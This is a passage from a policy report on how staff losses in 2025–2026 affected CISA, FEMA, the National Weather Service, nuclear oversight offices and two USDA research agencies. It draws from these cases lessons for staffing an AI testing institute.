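| Stopped or mostly stopped | Strategic planning, new technical tools, new guidance, outreach to partners, and work on the rule that will require companies to report cyber incidents |

None of the seven public meetings planned for the incident-reporting rule took place. The rule, which would give CISA more reports to work with, fell further behind because CISA's staff could not work on it.

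Prevention suffered most because staff could mainly do work that protected life or property from an imminent threat. DHS (2026), describing the effects of a lapse, explained that much of CISA's work was prevention and preparedness, which is hard to connect to any one imminent threat. Testing an AI model before its release would be similarly hard to justify, because nobody can point to a specific attack that the test will prevent.

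The lapse also led staff to leave. The six resignations from the threat-hunting and incident-response team came a few weeks into it, and Andersen told Congress of a "continued flow of people out the door". He told The Record he expected lasting damage to recruitment because technical workers would no longer see CISA as a good employer. The lapse was DHS's third since October, and by 25 March the department had been without funding for 85 of the previous 176 days.

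However, the lapse accounts for only a small part of the agency's total losses. MEAWW reported that Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, had said CISA lost about 1,100 employees during the lapse, but headcount fell by only about 140 between February and August 2026. The 1,100 figure matches the fall since January 2025, so it probably describes the whole period. At the March hearing, when Andersen blamed the lapse for suspended meetings with partners, Representative James Walkinshaw replied that CISA had shut down advisory committees and lost much of its workforce long before the lapse.

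DHS recalled its furloughed employees in April, before Congress had restored the funding. About 1,200 of them worked at CISA, according to Federal News Network's *DHS calling furloughed staff back to work despite shutdown* (2026).

### A more focused agency or a weaker one?

CISA's leaders have argued that a smaller agency can do its core work better. In January, Gottumukkala told Congress that CISA needed "not a larger" workforce but "a more capable and technically skilled one" (*Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). He said the agency was returning to the mission Congress gave it in 2018, cutting duplicated work and concentrating on federal networks and critical infrastructure. Andersen has called for "ruthless prioritization" of cyber risks with physical consequences, such as an attack that shuts down a water plant.

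This argument has some merit. An agency that tries to do everything may do its most urgent work badly, and CISA had taken on many tasks since 2018. Some of the cuts also followed a clear policy, such as ending most election work, although the House later approved a budget directing CISA to restart its election security programme.

But CISA shrank mostly through buyouts, so managers had little say over whom to keep. Jack Cable, a former CISA employee who now runs a software security company, told lawmakers in 2025 that the agency had "lost its very best". Some of the strongest evidence against the claim that CISA only shed less important work comes from its own leaders. Gottumukkala told Congress that CISA did not need a larger workforce, but eleven weeks earlier he had written in a memo to staff that the loss of personnel "has limited CISA's ability to fully support national security imperatives".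 He added that CISA had to hire highly qualified people by the end of September 2026.

### Hiring while planning further cuts

In late March 2026 DHS approved CISA's request to fill 329 posts that the agency called critical. In June Andersen said roughly 180 tentative offers would go out that month. Mullin told a House hearing that CISA probably needed about 2,800 people, 600 more than it had. He expected rebuilding to take about 12 months, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director.

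Hiring was slow. In late August it was still unclear whether CISA had filled any of the 329 posts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In September, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 people. They were still waiting for clearance, and the agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

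On 25 November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months and was no longer bound by the usual hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* noted that the White House did not say how this would change total staffing. If nobody else left, 600 hires would bring CISA to Mullin's target of 2,800, still about 500 fewer than in January 2025. The first 200 or so arrived about eight months after the 329 posts were approved and more than a year after Gottumukkala's memo.

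Meanwhile, the administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would abolish about 867 of CISA's posts. MeriTalk put the funding cut at $385 million, while The Record put it at more than $700 million. With around 1,000 vacancies, CISA could lose these posts without dismissing anyone, but it would then have room for only about 130 new people, too few to carry out its hiring plan in full. House appropriators sided with the hiring plan and advanced a bill with about $400 million more than the White House had requested, including $31 million for critical hires. Neither chamber had passed a final budget for the agency by late August.

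The mixed signals may put candidates off. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Bhakta that the way the government had treated its employees made it an unattractive place for cyber professionals to work. A candidate with other offers has to weigh the risk that the next budget will abolish the job.

CISA has not had a confirmed director since January 2025. Michael LoSapio, the current nominee and head of information security at the software company Palantir, told senators on 19 November that more money does not necessarily mean more security. He would not commit to seeking a larger or smaller budget before studying the agency's gaps.

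### Who is measuring the damage?

Five House Democrats asked GAO on 20 August 2026 to study how the cuts had affected the agency. "Little is known about the impact of these workforce reductions on CISA's programs", they wrote in their letter (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). They asked how the workforce's size, location and contractor support had changed, which activities had changed as a result, what data CISA used to plan its staffing and whether its hiring matched its mission.

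GAO confirmed it had received the request and said it was still deciding whether and when to do the work. By late November, there was no public sign that a review had begun. Even if GAO agrees, it may struggle to get answers. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* reports that several agencies withheld information during an 18-month audit of how the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used government data, and that two did not respond to requests about their systems. One agency's lawyer argued that GAO had no authority to audit the agency at the request of a committee's senior minority member. GAO rejected that argument, but the request about CISA also comes from members of the minority party and could meet the same resistance.

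Three of the same Democrats introduced a bill on 21 September that would make CISA assess whether it has the staff and skills its mission requires, including in threat hunting, incident response and risks from AI. CISA would have to consult states and other partners and report within a year of the bill becoming law, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. CISA's director would be responsible for the assessment and would have to tell Congress about any shortages while working for an administration that has proposed cutting more posts.

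## What happened when the US disaster agency lost staff?

In fiscal 2025, 4,321 people left the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), 55% more than the year before. The agency hired only 134 people in the seven and a half months that followed. Nobody had worked out how many employees FEMA needed, so there is no good estimate of how much capacity it lost. The best-documented failure of the period was tens of thousands of missed calls after the Texas floods of July 2025. The main cause seems to have been a lapse in funding for the contractors who answered the phones, rather than the loss of staff. The Department of Homeland Security took five days to approve more funding.

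FEMA, like CISA, is part of DHS. It coordinates federal help after disasters and pays for rebuilding that can take years, so in June 2026 it still had work to do on 1,079 declared disasters, emergencies and fires. It is hundreds of times larger than CAISSI but has a similar staffing problem. It needs trained people for events it can't schedule, and those people usually have other work when one happens.

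### How the auditors worked

Most of the evidence comes from GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), an audit that ran from April 2025 to August 2026. The auditors obtained payroll totals and FEMA's counts of staff who had taken a buyout. They read orders, memos and plans, and interviewed officials at headquarters and in all ten regional offices. They compared FEMA's decisions with the government's workforce planning guide, under which agencies should analyse their current staff, forecast the staff they will need and measure the gap.

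GAO's approach gives good evidence of how many people left and whether anyone planned for the departures. It gives weaker evidence of how the losses affected disaster victims, because GAO had no comparison group and relied mostly on officials' accounts.

FEMA's staff shortage is hard to measure after 2024. FEMA used to set staffing targets for each disaster role, and GAO found that the agency was about 35% short of them at the start of fiscal 2022. In 2025 FEMA suspended the targets and assigned disaster roles to employees who had never had one. The number of people in a role could then rise without FEMA hiring anyone, so GAO did not calculate a more recent shortage.

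### Who left and who arrived

| Period | Average number of employees | Hired | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 22,855 | 3,952 | 2,767 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 23,863 | 4,275 | 2,791 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 25,134 | 2,907 | 4,321 |
| 1 October 2025 to 16 May 2026 | 21,742 | 134 | 2,545 |

The average for fiscal 2025 is the highest in the table, even though 1,414 more people left than joined. Annual averages don't show the fall within the year. According to a September 2025 report in GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, FEMA had about 25,800 active employees at the start of January 2025 and about 23,350 by June. The figure reported in April 2026 was 20,968. If the counts are comparable, FEMA shrank by nearly a fifth in 15 months.

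A hiring freeze ran from January 2025 to May 2026. Most of the 2,907 people hired in fiscal 2025 probably joined before the freeze, since that fiscal year began in October 2024. DHS recognised five occupations at FEMA as mission-critical, but officials told GAO that they could not recruit from outside even for those. When DHS partly lifted the freeze, it approved hiring for 347 priority positions, about 5% of the number of people who had left since October 2024.

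About 1,500 FEMA employees took a buyout, early retirement or deferred resignation between January 2025 and January 2026. Headquarters lost 5% of its staff through these offers, and the regional offices lost between 4% and 14%. David Richardson, who became FEMA's acting head in May 2025, told NPR (*He tried to eliminate FEMA*, 2026) that he had arrived with a plan to cut headquarters from about 6,000 people to no more than 2,000 by November. Instead, some regional offices, which are closer to the disasters, lost a larger share of their staff than headquarters did.

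FEMA also dismissed 159 probationary employees in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them in February. They made up less than 4% of the year's departures, but officials told GAO that some had specialised skills or held posts that were hard to fill. The group included engineers, grant specialists and people who check that rebuilding projects comply with environmental and historic preservation rules. A vacant environmental post can delay a rebuilding project that already has money and builders.

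In January 2026 FEMA also let the terms of 148 temporary disaster workers expire (court filings give slightly different counts). GAO found no evidence that anyone had assessed how this would affect disaster response. A coalition of unions, nonprofits and local governments sued, and the government began offering the workers new terms a few months later. Although this reversal was fairly quick, only 94 had accepted by 7 May, while 14 had declined and 40 had not replied.

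### The loss of senior leaders

FEMA normally employs 95 to 100 senior executives, the top rank of career managers. Between 20 January 2025 and 10 January 2026, 58 of them left, compared with an average of just under 13 a year over the previous three fiscal years. Only 24 of the 58 left through the voluntary programmes, so a ban on buyouts for senior staff would not have kept most of them.

Some of these people had experience that a new manager would need decades to match. GAO described one who had deployed to more than 210 events and another who had managed over 100 declared disasters and emergencies. By mid-June 2025, two weeks into the hurricane season, FEMA had filled only half of its senior executive posts.

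Officials at headquarters and in seven of the ten regions told GAO that the departures had left them with less leadership and less knowledge of how the agency works. Some regions had many acting managers, who were newer to their roles and in some cases were still paid their old salaries. But one region reported that losing leaders had not significantly affected it. GAO did not name the region or explain the difference. The region may have lost fewer leaders or had stronger deputies, and in either case the agency's overall figures would be a poor guide to that region's condition.

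In Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster Response, Federal Watchdog Says*, a FEMA spokesperson said that "no position is without experienced leadership" and that the agency was ready for the 2026 hurricane season. Acting managers can be experienced. But the season was unlikely to test the claim hard, because federal forecasters put the chance of below-normal Atlantic hurricane activity at 55%.

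FEMA also lost the use of staff it was still paying. In August 2025, 34 employees publicly signed a letter warning that the administration was undoing the improvements FEMA had made since Hurricane Katrina in 2005. DHS put them on leave the next day and did not let them return to full duty until 30 April 2026.

### Cuts without an analysis of the work

GAO's main finding was that FEMA and DHS made these cuts without analysing what work FEMA had to do or how many people it needed. They did not check whether FEMA could still carry out its mission after the voluntary programmes, and they did not limit the offers to areas with staff to spare.

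Managers at FEMA reviewed requests for a cash payment to leave, because the agency had to abolish the post of anyone who took it. Nobody made a similar check on deferred resignation or early retirement, and managers had no say when an employee combined the payment with another offer.

FEMA struggled partly because it had no strategic plan. It withdrew its old one in May 2025 and had not replaced it by July 2026. Officials were waiting for recommendations from a review council that Trump had set up in January 2025, which missed three deadlines before it reported in May 2026. In April 2026, FEMA officials told GAO that without the council's direction they were "wandering around in the dark".

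FEMA did analyse its staffing needs in late 2025, but it did not use the result. DHS had told the agency to build a staffing plan from the bottom up, and FEMA's programme and regional offices examined their work and recommended keeping about 23,000 employees. The plan that FEMA sent to DHS in December proposed keeping 11,383. GAO, which relied on court filings for this episode, found conflicting explanations for the lower figure and no sign that it reflected the agency's workload.

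The offices that gave the figure of 23,000 had an interest in keeping their staff. GAO also did not show that FEMA needed every employee it lost. Richardson told NPR that an agency can do more with fewer people "to a degree" and that having too many is self-defeating. That may be true, but FEMA skipped the kind of analysis needed to find the right number. Older evidence suggests that the agency had too few disaster workers. In October 2023, 13 of the 23 groups in its disaster workforce had less than 70% of their target staff. Recruitment had reduced that to nine groups by November 2024.

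DHS accepted GAO's recommendations to write a new strategic plan, analyse the workforce and use the results in future staffing plans. It said that work on the strategic plan would wait until the Senate had confirmed a FEMA administrator, and that the workforce analysis would wait for the outline of the plan. The Senate confirmed one later in August, but GAO still lists all three recommendations as open. GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring such an analysis before significant workforce decisions. (A 2006 law already limits how far DHS may reduce FEMA's capability, and the coalition's lawsuit relies on it.)

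### A disaster role for every employee

In April 2025, FEMA tried to make up for some of the losses with a memo called *Every Employee is an Emergency Manager*. The memo gave nearly every full-time employee a role in the disaster workforce and required them to be available to deploy. For example, someone in the policy office might also serve as a logistics specialist.

After Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the Southeast within two weeks of each other in 2024, FEMA deployed a record 13,500 employees. Some lacked full training, and some were grant managers who did not normally work on disasters. According to GAO, less experienced staff at recovery centres often had to pass applications for aid to colleagues who knew the system better, which added to those colleagues' workload and slowed everyone down. In December 2024 about 500,000 applications for aid were waiting. Training people before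 a disaster should prevent some of these problems, and officials in some regions told GAO that reviewing everyone's role had helped them find gaps in skills.

However, employees given a role still have to qualify for it through training and experience. FEMA's field operations staff had been warning since 2023 that the agency could not train people fast enough for very large or simultaneous disasters, and the cuts then removed some of the trainers. FEMA tracked how often employees accepted a deployment, but it did not assess whether the policy would make up for the people it had lost.

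Every employee who deploys also leaves other work behind. To respond to Hurricane Helene, FEMA's mid-Atlantic region sent 75% of its staff to Virginia and had to take people off earlier disasters. The policy can move effort to the most urgent task, but it doesn't increase the total. An AI institute that put its standards writers on call for incidents would face the same trade-off.

Figures on readiness show that FEMA was already stretched before the cuts. This is the share of its main disaster workforce that was free to deploy at the start of each hurricane season:

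| Start of hurricane season | Share available |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% |
| 2022 | 34% |
| 2023 | 24% |
| 2024 | 17% |
| 2025 | 12% |

Most of the decline came before 2025, mainly because earlier disasters were keeping staff in the field. The staff losses may explain part of the last drop, but GAO did not separate the two causes.

### Fewer people to borrow

FEMA can also call on the Surge Capacity Force, which is made up of volunteers from other parts of DHS and other federal agencies. About 1,290 of them helped after Helene and Milton. In June 2025 officials told GAO that they planned to use the force to fill the gaps left by staff departures at FEMA.

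But the agencies that lend these people, such as the Transportation Security Administration and the Treasury, had lost staff in the same round of cuts. FEMA expected 600 volunteers for the 2025 hurricane season and only about 240 for 2026, according to GAO. That is less than a fifth of the number who deployed in 2024.

A reserve like this works well when only one agency is short of staff, but it fails when a single policy shrinks all of them at once. CAISI draws on experts from other federal agencies for some of its testing, so it would have the same problem in a government-wide cut.

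### The Texas flood helpline

Flash floods in the Texas Hill Country killed more than 130 people in July 2025. Survivors can apply for federal aid through FEMA's helpline, where many of the staff are private contractors. The call figures in the table come from an April 2026 report in GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. The account of the contracts comes from NPR's *DHS took 5 days to fund Texas flooding hotline, federal records show*, which drew on public contract records and internal FEMA documents.

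| Date in July 2025 | Calls answered | Calls missed | Share answered | Average wait | Contract funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 | 1,606 | 4 | 99.8% | Seconds | In place |
| Saturday 5 | 3,018 | 9 | 99.7% | Seconds | Lapses |
| Sunday 6 | 846 | 1,517 | 36% | 25 minutes | FEMA staff file paperwork with DHS noting the lapse |
| Monday 7 | 2,613 | 13,806 | 16% | 60 minutes | None |
| Tuesday 8 | 3,602 | 12,037 | 23% | 61 minutes | None |
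| Wednesday 9 | 3,715 | 11,311 | 25% | 62 minutes | None |
| Thursday 10 | 5,047 | 7,245 | 41% | 40 minutes | Richardson asks for approval; it comes late in the day |
| Friday 11 | 9,456 | 15 | 99.8% | Seconds | Restored |
| Saturday 12 | 3,725 | 13 | 99.7% | Seconds | Restored |

The averages cover only people who got through. In his 10 July memo to Noem, who still ran DHS, Richardson wrote that survivors were waiting more than 90 minutes.

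FEMA gave GAO a different explanation for the missed calls, saying it had halved its extra call-centre support in early 2025, once calls about the 2024 hurricanes had returned to normal. This may have left the helpline with less spare capacity, but it does not explain the timing. The centres answered almost every call on Saturday and far fewer on Sunday, months after the reduction. On 11 July, the day after the approval, they answered more than three times as many calls as on the Monday. FEMA's loss of its own employees does not explain the timing either, because those losses did not begin that Saturday night and reverse the following Friday. A sudden stop and restart in contractors' pay explains the pattern much better.

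NPR concluded that a new approval rule appeared to have delayed the money. In June 2025 DHS had ordered that Noem personally approve every FEMA contract, grant and award above $100,000. The call-centre agreements cost millions of dollars a month. Under earlier administrations the head of FEMA could approve spending of that size, according to Deanne Criswell, who ran the agency under President Biden. NPR could not establish when Noem or Richardson first learned that the funding had lapsed.

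FEMA may also have asked too late. Criswell said a request should have gone in long before the money ran out. The funding had to be renewed every 30 days, which Christopher Byrne, a retired federal contracting officer who reviewed the orders for NPR, thought created an enormous workload for an office short of staff. Losing employees could have contributed indirectly if the people who would have renewed the funding in time had left or were too busy, but nobody has shown that this happened.

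Richardson told a House hearing on 23 July that "there was never a lapse in contract". Byrne called this "splitting hairs", because the overall vendor agreements had stayed in force but funding under them had stopped. An AI testing team could lose its rented computing power in the same way unless someone arranges renewals well in advance.

### Which calls did FEMA answer?

Richardson also told the hearing that FEMA had answered the vast majority of calls, all within three minutes. The agency later explained that he meant only "intake" calls, which come from people registering for aid and take priority over calls about existing cases. It told Congress that it answered 82.1% of intake calls on 7 July, the day it missed 84.1% of all calls. Frank (2026) reported in *FEMA said it answered the phone during the Texas floods* that Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, did not believe both figures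 could be right.

They can both be right, but only if few of the calls were intake calls, from people registering. FEMA answered 2,613 calls that day. Even if all of those were intake calls, they could make up 82.1% of intake calls only if there were no more than about 3,200 among the day's 16,400 calls. A total that low is possible, since the floods led to only 10,645 applications for aid by the end of September, but FEMA declined to give Frank the number of intake calls. Even if FEMA's figure is correct, it leaves out most of the people who called that day, including survivors of earlier disasters who were still waiting for help.

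Heavy demand alone does not explain why FEMA missed 58% of calls over the nine days in Texas. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, it missed a smaller share, 41%, while receiving an average of 85,000 calls a day, nearly ten times as many as during the Texas floods. During the Los Angeles wildfires in January 2025, it answered 99% of calls.

### Delays to recovery money

Some officials told GAO that the extra approval required by the $100,000 rule had also delayed grants, and officials in six of the ten regions said that losing the employees who oversaw grants had made things harder. Both problems make money arrive late, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay each one caused.

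Mullin withdrew the rule in April 2026, after replacing Noem. In September, FEMA employees told NPR that the parts of the agency that handle recovery were still understaffed and struggling to get long-delayed money to the states. Lack of staff was therefore probably part of the problem, although a backlog can outlast its original cause by many months.

### The National Weather Service

The National Weather Service tries to warn people before the disasters that FEMA responds to. It lost about 15% of its staff to the 2025 cuts, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. By the summer of 2026 it was recruiting hundreds of entry-level staff. In *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins*, Harvey (2026) described the agency as reorganising while it filled posts left empty by the cuts. Its headcount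 can recover much sooner than its experience, because new forecasters have yet to work through a season of severe weather.

A national average does not show which forecasting offices were short of people, or whether their warnings got worse. The clearest effect on operations was a loss of data. Weather balloons, which offices normally launch every 12 hours, measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind up to about 100,000 feet. *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* (Pillion, 2025) reported the first reductions in March 2025. The president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the losses to taking bolts out of a steel building, since nobody can say how many can safely be removed. At least 13 of the nearly 100 launch sites stopped or reduced launches that year, according to CBS News Detroit's *National Weather Service ordered to resume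 twice-daily weather balloon launches*. The NWS has since told its offices to return to the normal schedule.

The evidence that this harmed forecasts is weak. When an ice storm hit northern Michigan in March 2025, two balloon launch sites in the area had gaps in their data. CBS News Detroit quoted its own chief meteorologist as saying that the forecast had shown devastating ice but that the storm was still worse than expected. The missing data may have contributed, but forecasts also go wrong when every balloon is launched, so one storm can't show whether the gaps made this forecast worse.

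Tucson, Arizona, shows how easily the causes of forecast errors can be confused. Staff cuts disrupted weather balloon launches at the city's NWS office in 2025, and the launches stopped completely after 25 January 2026. The Arizona Daily Star's *Global helium crisis sucks air out of Tucson weather balloon flights* first reported a local meteorologist's explanation that helium was scarce. A spokeswoman for the NWS's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), later said that a supplier could not safely reach the rooftop launch site. Patrick Bunn, a weather modeller at the University of Arizona, said there had been "a few busts" in local forecasts, including a storm predicted a day too early. Neither explanation for the stoppage involves staffing, so the layoffs probably did not cause those errors.

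A better test would use the method of the Little Rock study to compare forecast errors near the sites that lost launches with errors near similar sites that kept them, before and after March 2025. The data should exist, because researchers can check every forecast against the weather that followed.

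## Which work depends on scarce experts, and how long does it take to replace them?

Model testers and the people who read AI agents' activity records are probably the hardest staff for an AI body to replace, because they need rare skills, access to secrets and unwritten know-how. A report desk could have new staff working within weeks. The best evidence on how long recovery takes comes from other agencies. Two US farm research agencies lost about half their staff around 2019 and took two to three years to return to their earlier size, and even then most of their employees were probably newcomers. In nuclear oversight, some posts need a year or more of training, and a few can need ten years.

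### Four tests of scarcity

A manager can judge how exposed a task is by asking four questions. Can the body hire someone with the skill quickly? Does the work need a security clearance, or privileged access such as permission to use an unreleased model? How much of the job is unwritten know-how? And how long does a capable newcomer take to learn it? The answers add up to a delay:

time to replace = approval to hire + recruitment + clearance + training

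CISA's first 200 or so recruits arrived about eight months after the agency got approval to fill its critical posts. If a new model tester took that long to arrive and another six months to become useful, the post would lack a capable tester for 14 months. Some steps can overlap, since recruits can often do unclassified work while waiting for clearance. Training takes longer when the person who knew the job has already left.

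The table applies the four questions to seven tasks. Entries marked with an asterisk are based on evidence, some of it from similar jobs at other agencies. The other entries are judgements.

| Task | Can the body hire quickly? | Clearance or privileged access | Unwritten know-how | Training for a capable newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models' cyber abilities | No* | Both, for some of the work* | A lot | Several months |
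| Testing models' biological abilities | No | Both, for some of the work* | A lot | A year or more |
| Reading agents' activity records | No | Developers' logs, and sometimes clearance | A lot | Several months |
| Running secure computers | Sometimes | Both | Some, mostly about the body's own systems | A few months |
| Liaison with companies | Yes, but not someone the companies already know | Confidential information | Most of the job* | Months, to build trust |
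| Taking in reports | Yes | Confidential reports* | Little in simple cases, more in hard ones* | Weeks |
| Publishing routine results | Yes | Only for classified material | Little* | Weeks |

The entry on hiring cyber testers rests on CISA's slow recruitment. The entries on access for testers reflect CAISI's agreements with developers.

Cyber testers are probably easier to find than biological ones. Computer security is a large profession, and its members can practise on public targets. Many cyber tests also have a clear result, because the model either gets into the target or fails. A biological tester has to judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, usually without trying it. That takes laboratory experience as well as skill with AI models, and few people have both.

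Reading AI agents' records is the newest of these skills. Someone has to follow thousands of steps, spot the one that matters and know how the developer's software normally behaves. Other AI models can flag suspicious passages, but a person still has to check them and consider what the models may have missed.

Many engineers can run secure computers, but there is a risk that only one person has the administrator passwords and knows how the system fits together. A good handover can fix most of that in a few days, but it can't give a network engineer expertise in biosecurity.

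Liaison depends on personal contacts, as CISA found when companies no longer knew whom to share information with. Even intake, which looks simple, needs experts whom staff can consult, as FEMA's recovery centres did after the 2024 hurricanes. Routine publication holds up best, and CISA's catalogue of software flaws kept growing through both its staff cuts and a funding lapse. Publishing an evaluation of a new model is harder because a tester must first produce the result.

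### Shortages at the nuclear clean-up office

The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management oversees the cleanup of radioactive waste from nuclear weapons production. Contractors do most of the work, and federal engineers and scientists check it. An AI institute's testers are in a similar position because the companies they check know their own systems better than any outsider does.

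The office's staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Its vacancy rate rose from 17% in GAO's 2024 report to 45% at the end of September 2025. Of the 409 people who left in fiscal 2025, 312 did so voluntarily through deferred resignation. The departures included 180 people in occupations that the office considered critical to its mission.

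| Occupation | Staff at the end of fiscal 2025 | Left during the year | Vacancies | Vacancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General engineering | 174 | 69 | 179 | 51% |
| Nuclear engineering | 19 | 14 | 23 | 55% |
| General physical science | 117 | 55 | 51 | 30% |

If the office hired no nuclear engineers that year, it lost 14 out of 33, or 42%.

These vacancy rates depend on an estimate of how many people the office needs. GAO used the office's own fiscal 2023 figure of 1,515. The office now proposes a staff of 950, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026), and 856 employees would then mean a vacancy rate of about 10%, even with no new hires. A smaller staff might be enough if the office had less work, but in March 2026 officials told GAO that they did not plan to change the scope of the work to match any change in staff numbers.

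Staffing gaps at some sites are also worse than the national averages. Government Executive (2026) reported that 44% of posts for facility representatives, the employees who check safety on site, were vacant. The Carlsbad office in New Mexico had none left, and Los Alamos had one.

The office cannot fill these gaps quickly even if it finds good candidates. Facility representatives and federal project directors, who oversee large clean-up projects, need a year or more of training before they fully qualify, as Nuclear News noted. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, a project director can need up to ten years to qualify for certain projects. An employee who has been there for two to five years can still count as a new hire, according to Cary, in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*. Hanford's federal staff fell from 305 to 209 in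 fiscal 2025, which is a drop of 31%. (The 37% in the headline seems to come from dividing the 96 lost jobs by the average headcount for the year.)

The office planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026. If it did and nobody else left, it would have 1,030 employees, still 19% fewer than in 2023. Weapons Complex Monitor highlighted GAO's point that new hires at Hanford struggle to replace the knowledge of experienced colleagues who left.

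The shortage's effect on safety is harder to determine. Officials told GAO that vacancies had not yet stopped any work, Cary reported. To keep work going, the department hired support contractors and passed some tasks to the site contractors, which its own staff are supposed to oversee. In December 2025 it had 59 vacancies in posts it considered especially important to safety, and officials worried that overworked staff would burn out. In its 2024 report, GAO cited agency documents that linked earlier shortages to missed inspections, fires and radiation leaks, according to Nuclear News. Those documents listed staffing as one contributing cause, so they do not show how many accidents a full staff would have prevented. But the vacancy rate was only 17% when GAO published that report.

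### Nuclear security staff

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. In February 2025 the department dismissed some of the agency's probationary employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days (The Daily Climate, *Trump administration reinstates nuclear agency staff after mass firings*). Press reports put the number dismissed at 300 or more, while the department said it was fewer than 50. Officials had trouble reaching some of the dismissed employees, who had already lost access to their work email.

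The NNSA lost more staff in the slower decline that followed. Its federal staff peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 and had fallen to 1,755 by the spring of 2026, a drop of 11.9%, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026. GAO attributed the drop to very limited hiring and to voluntary retirements and resignations. The NNSA had also halted its workforce planning in response to presidential directives.

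*The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post on the GAO report, adds that NNSA staff in mission-critical occupations fell by 13.6%, from 983 to 849, a slightly faster decline than among other employees. The hiring freeze exempted national security posts, yet the NNSA hired only 35 people over four quarters while 256 left. Lack of money does not seem to explain this, since its appropriation for salaries and related expenses rose from $475 million to $525 million.

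Officials told GAO that the reductions had forced them to scale back some federal oversight, including of nuclear material security. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) also treated this as the main finding. One field office lost about 40% of its security oversight staff, Bureaucracy Times reported. Officials described less checking, which does not mean that any material went missing. But it shows that even an agency with an exemption and a growing budget can lose capacity in one of its most sensitive tasks.

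NNSA officials told GAO they hope that technology, including AI, will help a smaller staff do more, but that limited staff expertise and the rules for classified work restrict its use. An AI institute that tried to replace testers with software would face the same limits, although its staff should at least know how to use the software.

### A regulator that may have coped

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, is the best counterexample. Its staff fell from 2,957 to 2,477 between July 2024 and June 2026, but most NRC officials and outsiders told GAO they were not concerned about its ability to ensure safety or review applications on time. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes this finding and argues that simpler procedures matter more than staff numbers. The NRC recently took 14 months to approve construction of a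 new type of small reactor, finishing four months ahead of schedule. Its officials think new efficiency measures could remove the need for about 300 full-time posts.

That is a serious argument, because an agency that needs fewer hours for each review can work with fewer reviewers. But one fast approval is weak evidence of how the NRC will handle the many applications it expects, and GAO considered it too soon to assess the new measures. GAO's *Nuclear Power* also reported that the loss of staff had increased concerns about the stability of the NRC's workforce. A skilled team can manage with fewer people for a year or two and still have trouble when the next group retires. AI testing may also save less time this way, since models and test methods change too quickly for procedures to become standard.

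### Two farm research agencies after a relocation

The Department of Agriculture's relocation of two agencies in 2019 is the best evidence on how long recovery takes. The Economic Research Service (ERS) employs mostly economists, who study farming and food. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants. In June 2019 the department announced that most of their jobs would move from Washington, D.C., to the Kansas City area. Employees had about four months to decide whether to go. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) noted that the department had implicitly assumed in its economic analysis that nobody would leave.

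| | ERS | NIFA |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent full-time staff, September 2018 | 273 | 288 |
| July 2020 | About 150 | About 150 |
| September 2021 | 246 | 246 |
| June 2022 | 285 | 323 |
| Staff with two years' service or less, September 2018 | 16% | 18% |
| Staff with two years' service or less, September 2021 | 66% | 79% |

Both agencies passed their 2018 headcount between September 2021 and June 2022, two to three years after the move. Specialists returned at about the same pace. ERS had 165 economists in September 2018, 131 a year later and 168 by September 2021. Officials told GAO that the loss of managers had slowed the recovery, because too few people were left to help decide whom to hire.

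While the posts were empty, ERS's journal articles dropped by more than half, according to *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023), and it also issued fewer research reports. Its outlook reports on crops and other farm products held steady, because the law requires them and managers put them first. They also take only about four weeks to produce, while a research report can take two years. An AI body under pressure would probably also keep up its routine duties at the expense of new test methods.

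At NIFA, the median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. Delays were worse for "capacity grants", which provide regular funding to universities with agricultural programmes. In earlier years, between a third and all of these grants had received a first payment by the end of March. In 2020 none had, and the payments came about two months late.

A likely reason is that NIFA had lost seven of its eight budget specialists in fiscal 2019. It occasionally borrowed five people from another agency, and it hired four replacements between September and December and three more by March 2020. This restored the budget team long before the agency as a whole recovered, but the gap still delayed payments to universities across the country. The eight specialists were a small part of NIFA's staff, but everyone else's work on these grants depended on them. Losing a few secure-computing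 engineers could delay an AI institute's work in the same way.

By the end of fiscal 2021, the number of research reports was back to normal, and NIFA was processing competitive grants faster than in any of the previous five years. It is uncertain how much of the fall or the recovery came from staffing, because GAO had no comparison group and the pandemic and changes in procedure also affected the agencies' work. Counts of reports and articles also do not measure their quality.

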